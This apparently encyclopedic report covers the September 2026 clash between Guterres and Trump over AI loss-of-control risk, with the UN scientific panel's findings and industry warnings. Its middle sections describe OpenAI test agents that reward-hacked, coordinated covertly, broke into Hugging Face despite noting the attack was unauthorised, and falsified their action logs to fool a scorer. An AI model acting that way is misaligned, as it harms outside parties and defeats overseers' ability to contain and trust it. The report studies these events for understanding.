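# The UN Secretary-General's September 2026 warning on AI risk and Trump's dismissal of it

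## The United Nations and AI before September 2026

In September 2026 US President Donald Trump and UN Secretary-General António Guterres disagreed over whether governments should worry about humans losing control of artificial intelligence. In posts on 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On 16 September Guterres told reporters in New York that governments could not afford to ignore concerns coming from the people who develop the technology. *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (Slodkowski, 2026), published by Reuters, reported both statements. Presidents and prime ministers were due in New York the following week to address the General Assembly during its annual high-level week. Diplomats thought the Security Council might also meet on AI that week, and Trump was about to receive Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington. American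 and Chinese companies build almost all of the leading general-purpose models, so the two governments with the most power over the technology would soon be talking to each other and to other countries.

### What the UN can and cannot do

The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff. Article 99 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives him one political power of his own, which is to bring to the Security Council any matter he thinks threatens international peace and security. Otherwise he can make proposals, convene experts and issue warnings, but he has no vote and cannot bind governments. Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has held the post since January 2017. His second term ends on 31 December 2026, so the September 2026 high-level week was his last in the job.

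Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations. The Assembly also controls the UN's budget and can create new UN bodies, so a majority can set up an institution to study or discuss AI over American objections, but it cannot make the United States follow that institution's advice.

Only the Security Council can adopt decisions that every member state must carry out. A substantive decision needs votes in favour from nine of its 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto it by voting against. The United States or China can therefore block any binding Council rule on AI, however many other members support it. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so a permanent member acting alone cannot keep the Council from discussing a subject. A treaty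 would not solve the problem, because treaties bind only the states that join them.

In May 2026, Guterres told the Security Council that it too often "fails to act with unity and purpose", according to a United Nations transcript. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, saw some irony in the Council taking up AI, because its permanent membership dates from 1945 and the technology changes faster than diplomats can agree. Without American consent, the UN can offer only information, a meeting place and public pressure on AI, and its work since 2017 has consisted of these.

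### The words of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running programs or using websites, to pursue a task with little supervision. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, stop or contain an AI system. A misaligned model is a faulty product if its owners can still switch it off, and the graver fear is that they will be unable to. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. It could shorten the time people have to notice and fix such faults.

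"Guardrails" can mean any rule, test or technical limit meant to keep AI from causing harm. In the same week of September 2026, Trump used the word for existing American powers to regulate and prosecute companies, and Guterres used it for limits that the leading AI countries would agree among themselves. A race to the bottom is competition in which each party cuts safety because it fears that others will. Proposals to escape such a race call for either pacing or a pause. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development, while a pause is a temporary halt to some or all development of more capable AI. Either would need verification, which diplomats use to mean ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement. Engineers also use the word for checking that a system works as intended.

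### From a speech in 2017 to two new bodies in 2025

Guterres took up AI in his first months in office. In *The Secretary-General's video message to the Artificial Intelligence for Global Good Summit* (2017), from June of that year, he mentioned his engineering background and described advances "moving at warp speed". Three months later, in his first address to the General Assembly, *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2017), he listed seven threats, from nuclear weapons to the treatment of migrants. He gave AI two sentences under the sixth, which he called the dark side of innovation. He said AI could do a great deal for development and living conditions, but could also have a dramatic effect on labour markets and the fabric of society. He also said that governments were not ready and that traditional forms of regulation no longer worked, and he offered the UN as a forum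 where states, companies and academics could talk, but not as a regulator.

The Washington Times (2023) quoted Guterres recalling that only two other leaders "even uttered the term" that year. In 2018 he shifted his emphasis to war. He told the General Assembly that weapons able to select and attack their own targets could set off new arms races, and Xinhua (2018) reported that he called machines with the power to take human life "morally repugnant".

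AI became a respectable subject in 2023, after chatbots brought it to public attention. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI that year. In September, Guterres urged leaders to consider creating an organisation like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. He also convened an advisory body of 39 technology executives, officials and academics, including people from the United States, Russia and Japan.

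The advisory body published its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Two of its proposals led to the events of 2026, and both were much more modest than an inspectorate. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes them as a scientific panel, modelled on the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise. Member states accepted both that September in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that was part of the larger Pact for the Future. Guterres pressed leaders that month to act on the advisory body's work, and asked them whether AI was taking the world "to more freedom or more conflict" (The Star, 2024).

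On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly put the proposals into effect through resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN scientific panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, without a vote. Trump had been back in office for seven months, and his diplomats let it pass even though they were willing to oppose another text alone that morning. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that the American delegate requested a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, then cast the only vote against it.

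Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations and still expected help building its own AI capacity. The European Union's priority was the panel's scientific independence.

The panel and the Global Dialogue both have narrow mandates. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of any nationality. Each year they must produce a report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They may also publish thematic briefs and update the Assembly up to twice a year. They may assess evidence for policy but not prescribe it, and they may not cover military matters, including the autonomous weapons that had worried Guterres most in 2018. The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, academics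 and civil society groups. It lasts at most two days, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), and has no power to regulate or enforce.

### American opposition, September 2025 to February 2026

The consensus ended four weeks later, when the Security Council held an open debate on AI on 24 September 2025, the day before the Global Dialogue's formal launch. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarizes what each side argued. Guterres asked for a legally binding ban, by 2026, on lethal weapons that operate without human control, and for a commitment that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, told the Council by video that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and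 that scientists "still do not know how to design AIs that will not harm people".

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, responded for the United States at the Security Council: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He listed social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that he considered dangers to progress. Trump's dismissal of the warning in September 2026 therefore had a precedent in official US policy from a year earlier.

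Kratsios argued that broad regulation favours centralisation and stifles innovation, and that a powerful technology is more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest" if it is centrally controlled. On this view, a world authority over AI would itself be a danger. Even someone who accepts that AI is risky could find this persuasive, because whoever controlled the authority would control the technology, and the UN's members include governments that few people would want in that position.

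The American objection was weakest in treating the UN as a regulator. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, replied in NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that it misrepresented the UN to say it was getting into AI regulation, since regulation stays with sovereign states. Gill was right about the text of the resolution, under which neither body can make rules. The American objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process leads. The advisory body had imagined a dialogue that would work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI, and China's vice foreign minister told the same Council meeting that he wanted the UN in "a central role".

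Trump's speech that week was less hostile than Kratsios's. On 23 September 2025 he told the General Assembly that AI could be dangerous as well as very good. He announced that the White House would pioneer an AI verification system to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. He seemed to accept an international check on a shared danger when the United States designed it and it used AI as the tool.

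Guterres put forward 40 names for the panel, which he called the first "fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026). The Assembly would ordinarily have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in opposition, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states cast no recorded vote. Ukraine objected to only one name, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian who works for the state-owned bank Sberbank.

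In her explanation, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the organisation to keep to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. An Associated Press report in Newsday named her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, and quoted two further grounds. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had picked the members.

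These grounds are not equally strong. The panel has no authority to exercise, so nobody had asked the United States to cede any. The fear of authoritarian influence is also hard to reconcile with the panel's membership. China and the United States each have two members, but eight of the 40 members list an American university as a workplace in their biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, and others work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Any suspicion based on the list would apply at least as much to the technology industry.

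The complaint about transparency has more merit. The UN held an open call, received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and published its criteria. But two UN agencies and the UN's technology office then reviewed the candidates, and the Assembly could only accept or reject the finished list. Britain supported the panel, but its delegate urged the members to agree on and publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

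### The panel's first report

The 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, co-president of LawZero (a non-profit that researches safer AI) and founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. She is now also a professor at Columbia University.

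The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which had until July to report, describes three months of work, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The members ran no experiments because their mandate is to synthesise existing research. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the work, and UN staff supported it, but the UN had no right to review or approve the findings. The panel published a "preliminary" report of just under 60 pages, including references, on 1 July.

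The panel's report opens by promising balance, and much of it covers benefits. More than 3 million researchers use AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In India, an AI tool has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved the sight of thousands because clinics were available to treat them. The panel repeatedly says that AI helps where institutions, skills and data are already in place, and that most countries lack them. Much of the rest of the report covers harms already visible, such as sexual deepfakes, chatbots that flatter disturbed users, and models that work badly in most of the world's 7,000 languages, while a few paragraphs discuss loss of control over AI.

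Those paragraphs rest on the claim that AI is improving quickly. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cited work on the length of software tasks that leading systems can finish, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. That length has been doubling every four to seven months.

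Methods for testing AI models have not kept up with the models' progress. Models may have seen the test answers in training, and many tests have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and some mislead their testers, so a good result on a safety test may show only how the model behaves when tested. Companies design most of the safety evaluations of their own products, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel concluded that without independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

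The panel said the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", the panel wrote, and added that cases of agents doing so are accumulating. In laboratory settings, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel said present methods are poor at catching models that pretend to share their developers' aims, scheme towards aims of their own, or behave well only when they detect a test.

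The evidence on recursive self-improvement was more mixed. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. Models had improved since these results came out, so the panel called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The panel also wrote that developers "reportedly" use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress, which would also make loss of control more likely.

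The panel cited hacking as a danger already present. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With the help of such models, the makers of the Firefox browser went from fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 to fixing 423 in April 2026. Attackers could use the same ability that helped defenders find these flaws. AI companies kept the strongest of these models from general release, which led the panel to remark on how many decisions about public safety private firms now make.

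The panel described what it called an evidence dilemma, in which governments need evidence before they act, but conclusive evidence may arrive too late to prevent harm. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to voluntary codes, but few come with any measure of whether they work. The panel came closest to a recommendation on competition between states when it observed that countries could lower the risks, and escape "the race to the bottom", if they moved quickly and together to set common standards.

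The panel's members affirmed a broad consensus, though nobody had to endorse every point. They named no dissenters, so readers cannot tell which findings some members doubted, even though Britain had asked the panel to be open about this. The UN's climate panel uses set terms to state how likely its conclusions are and how confident it is in them. The AI panel did not grade its findings, and it put no probability on loss of control or any other catastrophe. It wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

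The members more readily admitted uncertainty about AI's effects on the economy and the risk of biological weapons. They could not say whether gains on individual tasks would lead to growth across whole economies, or how AI was affecting employment. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The members thought AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but said the size of that risk "remain[s] poorly understood".

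The panel firmly asserted that nobody can currently show advanced AI agents to be safe. It did not assert that they will cause a disaster, or that a disaster is likely. Both sides of the later dispute could cite this finding. A cautious government could treat the lack of a guarantee of safety as reason enough to act, as it would with a new aircraft, while a sceptic could reply that few technologies have ever come with one.

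The document also shows signs of haste. The panel called the jump in Firefox fixes a 1,000% surge, though its own figures show a rise of at least 1,300%. The executive summary compares new kinds of jobs with those of 1945, but the body compares them with those of 1940. The panel also cites a 2015 paper for its statement that reliable methods of control over highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped, though a paper from that year cannot show what methods exist in 2026.

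Bengio also chairs a separate project outside the UN, which published its latest findings in February in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), with the help of more than 100 experts. The UN panel cited that report for several central points, including the evidence dilemma and the remark about developer goodwill. Politicians who quote the two reports as separate confirmations are partly counting the same evidence twice.

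At the launch on 1 July, the co-chairs spoke more strongly than the panel's text, though Bengio stayed close to it. He said in the release from the United Nations (2026) that, with growing evidence of deceptive behaviour, science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users. Ressa went further, saying that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high on the present course, a judgment about tolerable risk that the panel as a body had not made.

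Guterres, who is free to address policy, told governments "Do not wait" at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), adding that "we can no longer say we did not know". He then left the podium to Bengio and Ressa, which he said was out of respect for the panel's independence.

The panel had timed its report for the first full session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres wanted the meeting to begin turning science into "shared action". The Dialogue's mandate is narrower. Governments can use it to compare their national rules and look for ways to make them compatible, but nothing said there is binding. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, when the panel will present its next annual report. The panel's members could publish thematic briefs on urgent questions before then, and did so in September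 2026.

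## The warnings from inside AI companies, July to 13 September 2026

On 16 September Guterres would ask governments to listen to people "on the front lines" of AI. Much of their concern by then stemmed from a break-in in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents that, without being told to, escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and datasets.

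### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym in which each agent receives software with a security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. The instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and how they behave. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices going through the agents' records.

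Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but on 8 July they began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and some of them assigned work to others. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

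The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was out of bounds. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and held back until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few declined to take part.

Breaking into another company also did nothing for the agents' scores. They had worked out the hidden data days earlier, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

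Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. On 16 July, still not knowing who was responsible, it disclosed the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. Two days later, the company announced its role in the intrusion. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

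The damage was modest. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets that appeared to relate to test material, along with internal credentials, a database and some code repositories. Hugging Face found that its released software contained no unauthorised changes, though Dubach cautions that the agents may have had the access to make them. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

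### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI and METR both published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and traced it to four patterns: cheating to earn reward, persisting at tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Complex cheating had become more common during an OpenAI training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training then reinforced it. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the messages, and testing resumed.

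Some of OpenAI's findings make the attack look preventable. The company had run the tests with fewer safeguards than its customers get. When it later repeated the exercise with ChatGPT's ordinary setup, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also has software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. These are the company's own measurements, and METR did not check them. A sceptic can fairly conclude that OpenAI neglected precautions it already had, but that is limited comfort because people often neglect precautions.

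METR's conclusions were narrower. Its agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning up to 13 July. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. It did find that agents had learned to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, all of which looked like small trials. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote in a summary under the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". That counts against reading the episode as a revolt, although a falsified record could also mislead a human reader.

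The three investigators had far more text than they could read, so AI agents did much of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. METR warned that the agents' summaries might be too charitable to the attackers or exaggerate how well the attackers had coordinated. METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 of free access to its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR also admitted that worry about deterring companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

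The incident was clearly a case of misalignment, but it is less clear whether it was a loss of control. For about 11 days OpenAI failed to contain agents it was supposed to be supervising, but once its staff noticed, they stopped the tests and locked the main model away. OpenAI wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". In late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, was still on hold.

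### Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability.

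Coxon resigned mainly because he was worried about recursive self-improvement. In posts quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he predicted systems that could soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that his colleagues' safety work could not withstand the pressure the companies were under, though he did not accuse them of faking it. Coxon, who had worked for two of the companies, thought they cared more about beating each other than about safety. The UN panel had described the same race to the bottom in July.

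He also wrote that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a line that Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* put in a headline. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and was staying there, backed him up. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger replied, as quoted in The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

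Hubinger also put his personal estimate of the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged that current models posed a low risk, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). His estimate is an informed opinion, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and another researcher with the same information could arrive at a very different figure. It is still notable that someone whose job is to make the technology safe publicly put the odds that high. His fear was about future systems, so the limited damage in July does little to refute it.

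### Amodei's essay

Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he shared much of Coxon's diagnosis. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. He was not asking anyone to stop training models, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

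Amodei said two things had changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, which was also Coxon's reason for leaving. Amodei wrote that since about the summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. His claim went further than the UN panel's report of 1 July, which had found the evidence mixed, but he was describing later events and could see inside a leading company. Outsiders had to rely largely on what Anthropic and its rivals chose to publish about their own progress.

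The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei argued that people should not dismiss it for doing little damage or treat it as one company's failure, since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. This is a dramatic reading of the evidence. METR did find agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, but OpenAI also found agents that got in each other's way, argued over tactics or quit.

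In the forecast that attracted the most attention, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and thought it could grow further.

Amodei forecast what a swarm could do by some point between March and September 2027, but he did not say that one would do it. The forecast assumes that models become much more capable while remaining about as misaligned as they were in July. OpenAI had already begun training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. If that works, the disaster might not happen even if the forecast is right about the models' abilities. But METR had not tested the fixes, and OpenAI expected other developers' models, including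 some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon.

Amodei had thought the calls in 2023 for a pause made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. In his view, if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

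He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
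2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies. He conceded that a company's own reports are not enough. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). How well embedded evaluators could verify a slowdown is a separate problem.

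The second step needs government help because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law, and the third is by definition a matter for governments. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked for a national law requiring tests of frontier models and letting the government block unsafe ones, and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. Anthropic was asking Washington to seek China's cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power. Those aims can coexist, as they did in Cold War arms control, but China has an obvious reason to see the call for cooperation as a cover for the restrictions.

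On 12 September, Anthropic promised to let inspectors in but did not promise to slow down on its own. Every step that would limit speed depended on other people. OpenAI, which had a more embarrassing summer than Anthropic, had by then paused some of its training.

### Who agreed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and Amodei's main rival, answered the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he wrote. He said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and that the company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Reece (2026), a software developer, quoted the reply in the blog post *Pacing the frontier* and remarked that the two men "don't agree on very much". According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Altman also told his staff that OpenAI was considering slower development. The company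 had already delayed its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AI with general human-level abilities is a greater danger than nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, did not join them. Altman's promise to admit evaluators was the only new commitment a rival made in response to the essay that weekend. The three competitors agreed on the need to slow down, but not on how much or who would go first. Trump, whose government would have to permit any deal to slow down, soon rejected the warnings.

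### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspected that the companies were asking for rules that would protect their own position. If a government slowed down all AI companies, today's leaders might keep their lead. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quoted, read the essay as an argument for ending open source and for putting "enormous technological and economic power" in Anthropic's hands. Anyone can download and run open-source or open-weight models, which compete with the paid services of Anthropic and OpenAI.

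Karpf (2026) gave a more careful version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thought Amodei believed what he wrote, but objected that every proposal in the essay happened to benefit Anthropic, whose own testing practices would be imposed on its competitors. He noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Karpf also attacked the comparison with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Banks must accept those supervisors by law, under threat of heavy fines. He predicted that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and does similar work for a fraction of the pay would eventually apply for a job there. He compared the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. This objection gets some support from METR, which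 admitted that after six days its investigators had felt pressure to stay welcome at OpenAI.

The request for relief from competition law drew similar suspicion. In October, Hanley and Rao called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). An agreement to slow dangerous research can look much the same on paper as an agreement to limit competition, so a government would have to supervise the first to prevent the second.

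Amodei had answered the general charge in August, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He preferred a form of pacing that would restrain only the very best models while others caught up, which he said "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". He also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power, and that fair institutions can limit the companies that hold that power.

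This answers the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small companies. It is a weaker answer to Karpf's point, because a rule can spare small companies and still suit Anthropic better than OpenAI or Meta. Amodei also sounded different in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant their position relative to each other, while his August remark was about the companies behind them. But the leaders must lose some advantage if challengers are free to catch up, so Palihapitiya has a point if coordinated pacing would preserve all of it.

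Coxon is harder to fit into the theory. He resigned two months before he would have received his shares, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Hugging Face detected the attack on it and reported it to the authorities before OpenAI had come forward, so the evidence for the attack does not depend on the companies' good faith. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to distrust their choice of remedy and to want someone other than Anthropic to write the rules for its evaluators, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that the agents did what both OpenAI and Hugging Face reported.

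## Trump's rejection of the warnings, 14 and 15 September

Amodei's essay came out on a Saturday, and Trump responded on the morning of Monday 14 September with a series of posts on his social network, Truth Social. KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters story, quoted several of them. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it. He added that his administration had already stopped people in AI from doing bad things, naming Amodei, whom he accused of posing as a "perfect little angel". In another post, which Boak (2026) quoted in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, he attributed the alarm to America's lead over every other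 country and wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

Later that day he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". In a post that Salon quoted, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots would be "marching into our cities". He grouped AI fears with climate change and his two impeachments.

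Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's interview at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* that Trump said the pushback served people who did not want AI to happen, and that these "could be political people" or China. He also called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and criticised states that refuse permits for data centres. Huang agreed with him and said he had seen through the complexities.

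Trump combined several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Whether people could lose control of AI is largely a scientific question, while whether current American law could prevent it is a legal one. Any gain for China from a slowdown would depend on how far behind its companies are and how they would respond.

### Whether the danger is a hoax

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so by using the word Trump was saying that AI will not take over and that the people who warn about it know this. Little supports the charge of deceit. Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did, Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk could only embarrass his employer, and the UN scientific panel, which no AI company controls, had raised similar concerns in July.

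Trump's prediction that AI will not take over is harder to test, because there are no past cases to check it against. He offered no evidence for it. He also rejected an easily dismissed scenario, robots marching into cities, which neither Coxon nor Amodei had predicted. Amodei's forecast was about a swarm of agents hijacking computers across the internet.

The comparison with climate change does not help him either. Scientists have measured the planet's warming for more than a century, while the fear of an AI takeover rests on laboratory results, a few incidents and a lot of extrapolation. Someone could reasonably accept that the planet is warming and still doubt the risk of an AI takeover.

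### The sceptical case at its strongest

Others have argued for doubt much better than Trump did. Huang, on the same stage, said that predictions of AI ending the world were "not grounded in science". But he also praised Coxon's "great courage" and said companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. If the people running an AI company feel it is out of control, he said, they should pause or pace their own work.

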